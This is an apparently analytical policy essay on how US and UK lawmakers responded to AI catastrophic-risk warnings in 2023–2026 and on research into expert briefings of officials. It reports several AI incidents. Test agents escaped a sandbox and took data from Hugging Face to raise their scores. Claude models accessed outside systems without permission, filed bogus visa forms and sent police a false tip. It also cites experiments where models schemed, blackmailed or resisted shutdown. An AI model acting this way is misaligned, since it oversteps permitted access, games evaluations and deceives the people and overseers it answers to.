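Members of Congress raised concerns about AI again at the June 2025 House hearing where Jill Tokuda asked about an independent superintelligence. The committee's official subject was competition with the Chinese Communist Party. According to Transformer, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, announced a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values, and Seth Moulton of Massachusetts suggested something like a Geneva Convention for AI. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail. A laboratory result and expert testimony prompted this hearing, and no one outside the laboratory had been harmed.

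In the same week, the Senate was considering a measure to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years, and a group funded by Meta was spending at least a million dollars on advertisements supporting it. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure, after opposition from Republicans such as Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and the governor of Arkansas, Sarah Huckabee Sanders. The vote left states free to regulate AI, though Congress still required nothing of the companies.

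### Spring and summer 2026

On 16 April 2026 a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI, described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). The topics ranged from AI pornography to the war with Iran. Eric Burlison of Missouri compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked what districts could do to attract AI firms. But many members were worried about Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic had restricted because it appeared able to hack banks and government agencies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put safeguards in place, and expected to find in ten years that "the house is on fire".

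The trigger this time was a company's announcement about its own product. Such an announcement is odd evidence because it can be both a safety warning and an advertisement. But it gives legislators a named model to ask about, which the 2023 statement did not.

The government's most forceful act of the year came in June, before any of the summer's incidents became public. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Export controls let the government stop sensitive technology from going abroad, so officials needed no new law. They also didn't need public alarm, which is evidence against the idea that governments act on AI only after a focusing event. Safety may not have been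 the only motive. Associated Press describes an "uncomfortable relationship" between Anthropic and the administration, and says the Pentagon had also tried to label the company's models a security risk.

In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* explains that the agents found a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software and used it to reach the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and the information they took from it raised their scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that over the following weeks Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered outside systems without permission, and that Meta reported an incident of its own.

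The Hugging Face case looks like a textbook focusing event, since it was sudden and unusual and pointed to worse to come. Yet Congress did very little about it for seven weeks. Sanger and Volz write in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that until September, many lawmakers had noticed AI only because voters disliked data centres. An open letter from more than 1,300 computer scientists, who deliberately echoed Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, did not change that. The administration introduced its voluntary security review for new models in early August, but Trump's June order had already called for one.

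One reason for the delay may be that the intrusion was hard to picture. Nobody was injured and there was no footage. Unlike with an oil spill, legislators had to know something about sandboxes and software flaws to see why it was alarming.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and posted a warning on X. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity by leaving. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, then publicly confirmed that developers held this belief. Hubinger put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10%.

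Members of Congress began responding within a day, although most were away from Washington. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation. The resignation also renewed attention to the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI had disclosed seven weeks earlier. Hawley announced an investigation into it, and Blumenthal wrote to Altman about it.

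There is also some direct testimony about what moved legislators. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) relays a report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. People with knowledge of the talks said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated it. Klobuchar said the bill would make developers test their models with government experts, with nuclear and biological threats in mind.

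Several things may explain why Coxon succeeded where 1,300 scientists had not. Bengio and others had testified in 2023, so a policy adviser quoted by Hindustan Times can't be quite right that most politicians had never before heard from a researcher. But few witnesses had given up a fortune the same week, as Coxon had. His claim also needed no technical background to understand, his former colleagues backed it, and the midterm elections were eight weeks away. He also spoke after the Hugging Face incident. Amodei had published a 20,000-word essay on AI's dangers in January, and *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) called it a must-read, but nothing comparable happened in Congress. An incident and a witness together seem to have moved Congress when neither had alone, though a single case can't establish that.

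Some of the proposals that followed the alarm were already under discussion before it. The week before Coxon resigned, Ted Lieu and Bill Foster had met the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to discuss a select committee on AI. This roughly fits Kingdon's account, in which people who already have a plan wait for an issue to get attention and then present the plan as the answer. Companies do this too. On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass safety legislation, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the AI "policy window" was open and that the company intended to use it.

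On 12 September Amodei published a second long essay, this time asking for a slowdown. Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face agents had also behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

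1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

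Altman and Elon Musk, founder of the rival company xAI, agreed within hours. The heads of three leading laboratories were now telling the government much the same thing as dissidents had.

The House had only four working days left before the election, and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, opposed emergency action. The AI bill he planned to bring to the floor dealt with data centres, which voters were complaining about. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* found no proposal close to becoming law, and the text of the bipartisan Senate bill was still unpublished. Many Democrats were already saying they would tackle AI in 2027 if they won. Voters had certainly made AI more important politically, but it is much less clear that they had drawn attention to the risk of extinction.

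### The view that the alarm was overblown

Many people in Washington thought the episode was an overreaction. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. At the April roundtable, Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, had said of AI, "I don't think it's going to kill us", although he also wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

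Anyone who took this view in September could point to the record. Extinction warnings had reached the Senate in 2023, and three years later the worst publicly known loss of control was a break-in that Amodei concedes hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. It also happened during a test of hacking skills, in which OpenAI had asked the models to hack something, though not Hugging Face. Estimates like Hubinger's 10% are judgements, and no one can check them against a track record. A legislator who discounts them is treating them as legislators generally treat forecasts of doom, most of which turn out to be wrong.

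The weak point of this argument is that both sides would have expected no catastrophe so far. The warnings were mostly about later, more capable systems. The July swarm mattered to Amodei because something more capable and equally misaligned could have done catastrophic damage.

In public, however, the critics talked more about motives. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, called Coxon's warning a coordinated media operation, and he and Cruz shared posts asking whether Coxon had worked with nonprofits that favour regulation. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Jensen Huang of Nvidia blamed the cybersecurity industry for stirring up fear. Vance found it strange that companies were begging for regulation, and he suspected "a Trojan horse". These suspicions may be reasonable, since large companies can use regulation to burden smaller rivals. They are relevant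 to whether Congress should adopt the companies' preferred rules, but have little bearing on whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

Sacks also made a better argument in remarks carried by WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He told the laboratories that if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, since they faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. The challenge is fair, and Amodei's essay answers it only partly. A company can delay its own models without asking anyone, but it can't make its competitors wait, and an agreement among them might be illegal.

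### Trump from September to December

Trump repeatedly dismissed the alarm. On 13 September, he said "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen. The next day he called himself "the Hoax Buster" on his social network and compared fear of AI to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That same day he phoned Huang, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, and told the audience over speakerphone that the robots would not be taking over.

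Amodei's essay may have hardened the White House's position, the opposite of its effect on Congress. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, argues that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the safety revolt as an attempt to take it from him. The boom was also holding up the stock market, and shares slipped on the Monday after the essay. Warnings from experts gave him one more elite to defy.

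Michael Garcia, a former official at the government's cybersecurity agency, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives also telephone Trump when they learn of a policy they dislike, and that the policy is then changed or dropped. He said some officials wanted to do more about safety but were afraid of "getting ahead of the president".

#### The Accord

Two weeks after the hoax posts, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

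- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it gains access to systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems

The clause on unintended access clearly reflects the summer's incidents. The outside auditor resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the Accord leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. The Accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord "a start", while Sacks took it as evidence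 that the companies were now accepting responsibility. Each could find support in the text, which allows that it may "make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

#### The task force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force led by Jay Clayton. It had its first case within a week. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models, during testing, had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public web form. The department had processed none of them, and no one had hacked its systems. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

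The task force replied that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents and repair the damage. Its leaders said this was "not optional" in a statement published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), but they named no penalty for companies that failed to disclose incidents. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The twenty bogus visa forms drew a sterner public response than the break-in at Hugging Face, most likely because the forms went to the government itself, though it also helped that there was now a task force to respond.

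The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

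#### After the midterms

The weekend after the Democrats' victory on 3 November, Trump told CBS that the risks were manageable, that he didn't "mind guardrails" and that he was ready to work with Democrats on them, provided the rules did not leave America in "a deep second position" behind China (quoted in Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). He had already said "we can put guardrails" at the golf resort in September, a day before the hoax posts, and had supported kill switches before that, so the interview does not clearly show a change of mind, though the election gave him a reason for one. He seems to have held throughout that some safeguards are fine and that the fear is nonsense, and to have stressed whichever suited him at the time.

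The administration's procedures changed more than its leader's opinions did. On 3 December task force officials met the six companies and set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. A board committee "will aim to" review compliance by the same January date. Unlike the September text, the deadlines make it possible to see which companies have failed to comply, but missing one breaks no law.

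### What became binding

| Measure | Date | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk | May 2023 | No |
| Biden's reporting order | October 2023 | Yes, until Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | No |
| Commerce Department action against Anthropic | June 2026 | Yes, for about three weeks and one company |
| Trump's pre-release security review | June to August 2026 | No |
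| Bills in Congress after Coxon's resignation | September 2026 | No, none was close to passing before the recess |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | No |
| Task force's demand for incident reports | October 2026 | Officials call it mandatory but have named no penalty |
| Auditor and control deadlines | December 2026 | No |

Both clearly binding federal measures came from the executive branch, which used powers Congress had granted for other purposes, so they were quick to impose and equally quick to remove. The strongest alarm of the period came in September 2026, and by early December it had led to promises, a task force and a schedule.

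Britain's record is similar. Sunak took up catastrophic risk in 2023 after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, without a British disaster to prompt him. No law followed. In July 2024 a new Labour government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had published no bill by the end of 2025. Britain did get a lasting testing institute, founded around the time of the Bletchley summit and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It has considerable expertise, but it depends on companies' consent to test unreleased models.

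California has gone further, without waiting for a crisis. After the veto of SB 1047, its legislators passed a milder law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Newsom signed two more bills in September 2026. According to LaCasse, SB 813 has the state designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, with a deadline of January 2028, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Both bills had been before the legislature since early 2025, and it finishes passing ordinary bills at the end of August in election years, so the September signings don't show that California was responding to Coxon. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act even earlier, in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

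In both places the binding rules came from bills that legislators had been working on for a year or more, even when hardly anyone was alarmed. Along the way, California's legislators lost the shutdown requirement that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Neither of the new laws there includes it, and Lieu is now trying to get it through Congress.

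## How expert briefing works, and whether it changes decisions

An expert briefing is a meeting or document in which someone with specialist knowledge explains an issue to a decision-maker. Briefings get far less attention than a resignation or a break-in, but they can continue when there is no news, and some campaigners believe they can eventually persuade a whole legislature. The evidence for this is limited because the best accounts of AI briefings come from the people who gave them and lack control groups, and the best controlled experiments are mostly about other subjects.

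### The forms it takes

The simplest form of expert briefing is a private meeting. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* is an interview with someone who began working on AI policy at the Center for AI Safety in March 2023. While helping the centre answer a government request for comments, the interviewee wondered how policymakers would react to ideas such as a new body to oversee advanced AI, and went to talk to congressional offices. In private, an official can admit to not knowing something basic, and the expert learns which parts of the explanation don't work.

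Group sessions reach more people at once, and Schumer's closed forums in 2023 are the best-known example. Universities also run courses. Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* describes a session in which a speaker told lawmakers about a study of the tasks in hundreds of jobs. The study found no job that machine learning could do entirely. Who gives the briefing matters a great deal, because a legislator who learned about AI at that session would worry about different things from one who had just met a group concerned with extinction.

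A briefing book can reach people who would never attend a course. The Federation of American Scientists booklet includes questions for officials to ask anyone proposing an AI policy, such as what evidence they rely on, what evidence would change their mind, and whether it is likely to arrive before the chance to act has passed. Officials could ask company lobbyists and campaigners the same questions, which makes them more useful than most handouts from visitors.

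Placed fellows are experts who work inside an official's office for a limited time. Wagstaff (2026), a computer scientist who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for almost two decades, describes joining Senator Mark Kelly's office as an AI adviser in 2023 through an American Association for the Advancement of Science fellowship. Unlike a visiting expert, a fellow can read a bill on the day it arrives, but the office may lose the fellow's expertise when the fellowship ends. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* argues for building independent expertise inside Congress, so that members depend less on fellows and industry briefings.

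In a model demonstration, officials watch an AI system do something worrying. The nonprofit CivAI has given such demonstrations to staff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and to a working group of legislators from several states, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. Officials have to take less on trust than they would in a lecture, because they can see what happens. But a demonstration can show only what existing systems do, so it is better suited to explaining misuse than how people might lose control of a system nobody has built yet.

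Crisis exercises are meant to fill that gap by having officials act out an imagined emergency. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game designed by AI policy researchers, players represent governments and AI companies and have to respond to one another's decisions. They may learn how little time they would have in a real crisis, or how badly they would need a direct contact in Beijing. They may also absorb the designer's assumptions, for example by leaving preoccupied with AI systems escaping because the script included an escape.

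### ControlAI's campaign among British legislators

The best documented case is ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, has published two accounts. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) covers the campaign up to mid-May 2025, and *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* extends the account to February 2026.

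From September 2024 to February 2026, García Martínez held more than 150 meetings, of which 140 were first briefings. Parliamentarians attended 126 of the first briefings, and only staff attended the other 14. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

#### How it got meetings

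ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI, but this was slow and there weren't many of them. Writing to parliamentarians without an introduction worked better than expected. If they didn't reply, García Martínez kept writing, reasoning that busy parliamentarians answer whatever is at the top of their inbox when they have time. Nobody got angry, and some were grateful for the reminders. At the end of each meeting, García Martínez tried to ask which colleagues might also be interested.

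This is an ordinary sales method, and it probably worked because parliamentarians had so little help with the subject. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have no dedicated staff at all. A 45-minute briefing was more than most of them could get from their own offices. Several also told García Martínez that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear from someone about the risks.

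#### What legislators heard

Around 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots for simple tasks such as drafting a speech. One staff member thought ChatGPT was good only for mediocre chicken recipes. The briefers therefore avoided jargon and assumed no background knowledge.

The briefers usually raised extinction by handing over the 2023 Statement on AI Risk and its list of signatories. García Martínez explains that if a campaigner simply says AI could kill everyone, the listener asks how, and the campaigner has to prove it with no particular authority. A listener who sees the list instead wonders why the people building AI would sign the statement. Some parliamentarians suspected the chief executives of hyping their products to attract investment. The briefers replied that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and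 that some company employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to warn the public.

The briefers then explained why the builders might be worried. Their slogan was that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that its developers can't find out what a system has learned by reading its code. According to García Martínez, parliamentarians were very surprised to hear that when AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down, no engineer has programmed them to. As evidence, the briefers cited experiments by the testing organisation Apollo Research in which models schemed against their developers.

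They also compared AI with other dangerous industries. They argued that AI companies should have to prove their systems are safe, just as engineers have to show that a bridge will bear several times its expected load and drug companies have to run trials before they sell a medicine. The comparison is easy to follow and makes a fair point about who should carry the burden of proof. It is less helpful about what would count as proof, because engineers know how to test a bridge but there is no agreed test for superintelligence.

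Some of the beliefs that came up in the meetings surprised García Martínez. One parliamentarian thought a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous. Others assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme, when it only has to work out that its developer's preferred strategy is not the best way to reach its goal. García Martínez also quotes an advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, about meetings with American offices. One member of Congress did not know that people can't normally read a language model's inner workings, and a district office director wanted materials explaining what a data centre is.

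The briefers kept the message short because a parliamentarian who signs something may have to defend it to a journalist or a constituent the next day. Even a persuasive argument is of little use to a campaign if the parliamentarian can't repeat it.

#### What it asked them to do

ControlAI asked each parliamentarian to support a four-sentence statement. The statement reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and public services, with superintelligence, which "would compromise national and global security". It says that Britain can secure the benefits and reduce the risks by "delivering on its promise" of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

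When ControlAI first showed the text to some MPs and staff, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of the parliamentarians García Martínez had met supported the text. By February 2026, it had more than 100 supporters from across the parties, or roughly 6% of the members of the legislatures concerned.

Signing the statement commits a supporter to less than the headline suggests. The sentence about extinction reports what other people have said, so it is true whatever the signer thinks of the risk. The Labour government had already promised the regulation the statement calls for, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy. The claim about superintelligence and security goes further but does not mention a ban, so it would be wrong to count the 100 supporters as votes for one. ControlAI began pressing more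 directly for a ban once parliamentarians knew the subject better.

#### Why it expected support to spread

ControlAI's strategy is based on the idea of common knowledge, which exists when everyone in a group knows something and knows that the others know it too. Suppose 60 MPs privately fear superintelligence, but each thinks the others would laugh. None of them speaks, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation. Privately persuading a 61st MP would change very little, but a public list of names could change a lot by showing every worried MP that there are others.

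In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how a small change in one person's threshold for joining in can transform the outcome of this kind of process. Suppose that one of 100 legislators will sign a statement alone, another will sign once one person has, another once two people have, and so on, up to someone who will sign only after the other 99. All 100 end up signing. But if the legislator who was waiting for one signature waits for two instead, the first legislator signs and nobody follows, even though opinion in the chamber has barely changed. On this view, ControlAI's briefings prompted early signatures that would not have appeared by themselves.

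García Martínez reports that the first supporters were the hardest to get, because nobody else had taken the risk. The number then grew steadily from about 10 to 40 or 50 as the briefings went on. After that, each new supporter took less effort. Existing supporters introduced colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and some parliamentarians got involved without being contacted by ControlAI.

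The published numbers suggest that something changed after May 2025. By then, one in three of just over 70 parliamentarians, or about 25, supported the campaign. García Martínez then gave roughly 55 more first briefings to parliamentarians, while the campaign gained at least 75 supporters. Even if each of those briefings had produced a signature, the total would have reached only about 80. The other 20 or more supporters may have declined at first and signed later, signed because of a colleague, or attended a briefing alongside another parliamentarian.

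It is much harder to show that 40 or 50 supporters was a tipping point. Growth that feeds on itself speeds up gradually, so almost any point can look like the moment it took off in hindsight. Monthly counts of briefings and signatures would help settle the question.

According to García Martínez, harms such as sexualised deepfakes had also become a political issue by then, and people could see AI advancing in daily life. Constituents were also writing to their MPs through ControlAI's email tool, which may explain some of the effect credited to colleagues' example. In the United States, according to *Talking to Congress*, fewer than 50 personalised messages can be enough for an office to consider the request, although high-quality studies of this at the federal level are lacking. The briefers had also had a year of practice and had presumably improved.

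#### How much the campaign proves

ControlAI had no comparison group of similar parliamentarians who were not briefed during the same months, so we can't know what the briefings achieved. Those who accepted a meeting may have been more open to the message than those who ignored every email, and some might have signed anyway after reading a newspaper. Nobody measured what the parliamentarians believed before and after the briefings.

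ControlAI is also reporting on its own work and has an interest in the campaign looking successful. García Martínez's accounts are candid about mistakes and difficulties, but they are still advocacy. The later one argues that the field should put more resources into people who do this job.

Signing a statement also takes a backbencher only a few minutes and doesn't commit them to any vote. García Martínez sensibly treats a signature as better evidence than compliments, because parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. Some supporters did more than sign. In December 2025 MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a prohibition on superintelligence, and in January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium. Stronger evidence would be supporters voting against their own party over AI, or using a rare chance to introduce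 a bill on it.

People who knew Parliament well said that no legislator would sign a statement with "extinction" in it, but more than 100 did. Whatever led the legislators to sign, we don't need a comparison group to see that these people had misjudged what a British politician could safely put their name to.

### Experiments on real officials

Economists and political scientists have run experiments on how officials respond to information, though on taxes, schools and aid programmes rather than AI. Some of the results are encouraging and others are discouraging, and the differences are informative.

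#### Mayors in Brazil

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest evidence that a briefing can change policy. It reports two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. One took place at a convention for newly elected mayors in 2016. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session about sending taxpayers reminder letters, a cheap way to collect more tax. An instructor presented the results of trials of such letters, took questions and handed out a short written summary.

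About 38% of the invited mayors attended. Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones and attributed the difference to the 38% who attended. Comparing attendees with everyone else would have been misleading, since mayors who choose to attend a session on tax research are probably keener than average. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. In the uninvited group, 32% were using reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by about 10 percentage points.

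That is a large effect for 45 minutes, but the standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Averaged over everyone invited, including those who stayed away, the gain was only about 4 points. Hjort and colleagues also found that tax officials in the mayors' municipalities had more accurate beliefs about the letters, which suggests that mayors passed on what they had learned.

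In the other experiment, 764 officials estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. They could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in exchange for the result of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their estimates roughly a third of the way towards it, though about a quarter of them did not change theirs. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favoured results that confirmed what they already thought.

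#### Good news and bad news

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied how people combine new evidence with old opinions. They recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Senior officials often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from people like these.

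Participants spread probabilities over the possible effects of a programme, such as cash payments to families whose children attend school. They then saw made-up study results and spread their probabilities again. The benchmark was Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical account of how evidence should change a belief. In this setting it amounts to

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

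where k depends on how certain the person was and how precise the study is:

k = variance of the old belief ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the study result)

Variance here measures uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a study finds 4. If the belief and the study are equally uncertain, k is one half and the new estimate should be 3. If the study is three times as uncertain as the belief, k is a quarter and the new estimate should be 2.5.

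Real people departed from this in two ways. They gave more weight to good news (results better than they had expected) than to bad news. With the most extreme answers excluded, k was about 0.17 higher for good news, but the gap shrank and lost statistical significance under a stricter exclusion. They also paid too little attention to how precise a study was, though the evidence for this was weaker and was significant in only one of three tests.

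Vivalt and Coville simulated how these habits would affect a typical participant who read six studies. The participant would expect a gain of 4.5 points, while Bayes' rule gives 4.1. The participant would also be too confident, because the range they considered 95% likely to contain the truth would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

Policymakers did not show significantly more bias than researchers, though the sample included too few policymakers to rule out modest differences. They knew less about the programmes than researchers did, but began with higher expectations of them and greater confidence. Every group responded better to a study's precision when shown its sample size than when shown an equivalent margin of error, so briefings may convey precision better by giving sample sizes.

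#### Councillors in Denmark

Politicians appear to interpret evidence much less well when it concerns something they already disagree about. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) gave Danish city councillors simple tables of invented figures and asked which of two service providers performed better. Of the 2,445 councillors they invited, 954 took part.

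In one table, the first school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, while the second had 47 and 9. The second school is the right answer because its satisfaction rate is higher, 84% against 77%, even though the first has more satisfied parents. When the researchers called the providers A and B, about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. In other versions they labelled one provider public and the other private, a distinction that divides Danish politicians. Councillors whose views the figures supported most strongly were then right 84–98% of the time, compared with 38–61% for those whose views the figures most contradicted.

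Baekgaard and colleagues expected that more evidence would help. They gave councillors one, three or five rows of figures, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between the councillors who most liked the answer and those who most disliked it grew from 28 percentage points with one row to 50 with five. The gap grew similarly when the public provider was better, but that increase was not statistically significant. The gap grew mainly because the councillors who liked the answer got better at finding it, while the others hardly changed.

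This is called motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to reach a conclusion they already favour. A councillor might also have been drawing on real knowledge of public and private schools, but the researchers had asked for a judgement from the table alone. A sample of ordinary Danes showed much the same bias. *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, a later study, found that politicians resisted attempts to correct the bias more than the public did. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen, two members of the Danish team, expect evidence to change political attitudes eventually, because few politicians can stay credible while denying something unambiguous for years, though their experiments did not test this.

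### What carries over to a risk with no track record

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that officials will give an expert their time. Brazilian mayors skipped other events to hear about tax letters, and British parliamentarians accepted meetings with a group they had never heard of. Someone who wants to brief officials about AI should probably worry less about getting a meeting than about what officials do after it.

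The finding that officials update on evidence is harder to apply to AI catastrophe. Hjort and colleagues could tell mayors that reminder letters raised tax compliance by about 12%, because researchers had sent letters to some taxpayers and not to others. Nobody can run that trial for an AI catastrophe. In the formula above, the "study result" becomes an expert's judgement with no known variance, so the official has to guess how much weight to give it. In practice, that means deciding how far to trust the expert, which is why the list of famous signatories helped ControlAI so much.

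Briefings on catastrophic risk are usually bad news. If officials discount bad news about AI as Vivalt and Coville's participants discounted bad news about aid programmes, they will react too little to warnings. Officials who are already overconfident will react even less. The same habit would make officials too ready to believe forecasts that are good news, such as a company's promise to cure diseases.

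The Brazilian and Danish results seem to conflict, since one team found no confirmation bias and the other found a great deal. The most likely explanation is that they asked about different subjects. A tax letter doesn't bear on a mayor's political identity, whereas views on the role of private companies in public services are part of what makes a Danish councillor left-wing or right-wing. In Britain, AI risk still seems to be more like the tax letter. García Martínez expected meetings with Conservative and Labour members to feel quite different, but found that a background in computing, or a child who works in technology, mattered more than party. There were signs in the US Congress of AI risk becoming a party issue. If it does, the Danish experiments suggest that adding evidence to a briefing will mostly help the people who already agree with it, which is a reason to brief policymakers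 early.

An official convinced by a briefing still needs something to do. The mayors could order the letters themselves, at little cost, and see the following year whether more tax came in. A member of Parliament can't order anyone to stop training a model, and will never get similar evidence that a catastrophe was prevented. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." ControlAI now brings up possible next steps earlier in its meetings. Still, most of what a single legislator can do is ask questions, make speeches and sign things, so even a completely successful briefing may not change policy.

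*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the closest thing to a controlled test of briefing on AI. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI. They randomly assigned each office to receive a story, expert information, or a plain description of the think tank. The messages also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. The researchers then recorded who clicked on links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

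Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories worked better. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another, described in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), was about Robert Williams, whom police arrested after a faulty facial recognition match. Legislators were just as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of party. Offices in states with better-resourced legislatures engaged more, which is a problem for anyone hoping to reach the legislators with the least help.

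These percentages measure attention, and a legislator can click on a link about AI without changing their beliefs. The messages also went out a year before ChatGPT and were not about catastrophe. No controlled trial seems to have tested whether a briefing, a demonstration or a crisis exercise changes what officials believe or do about catastrophic AI risk, though a limited search could have missed one.

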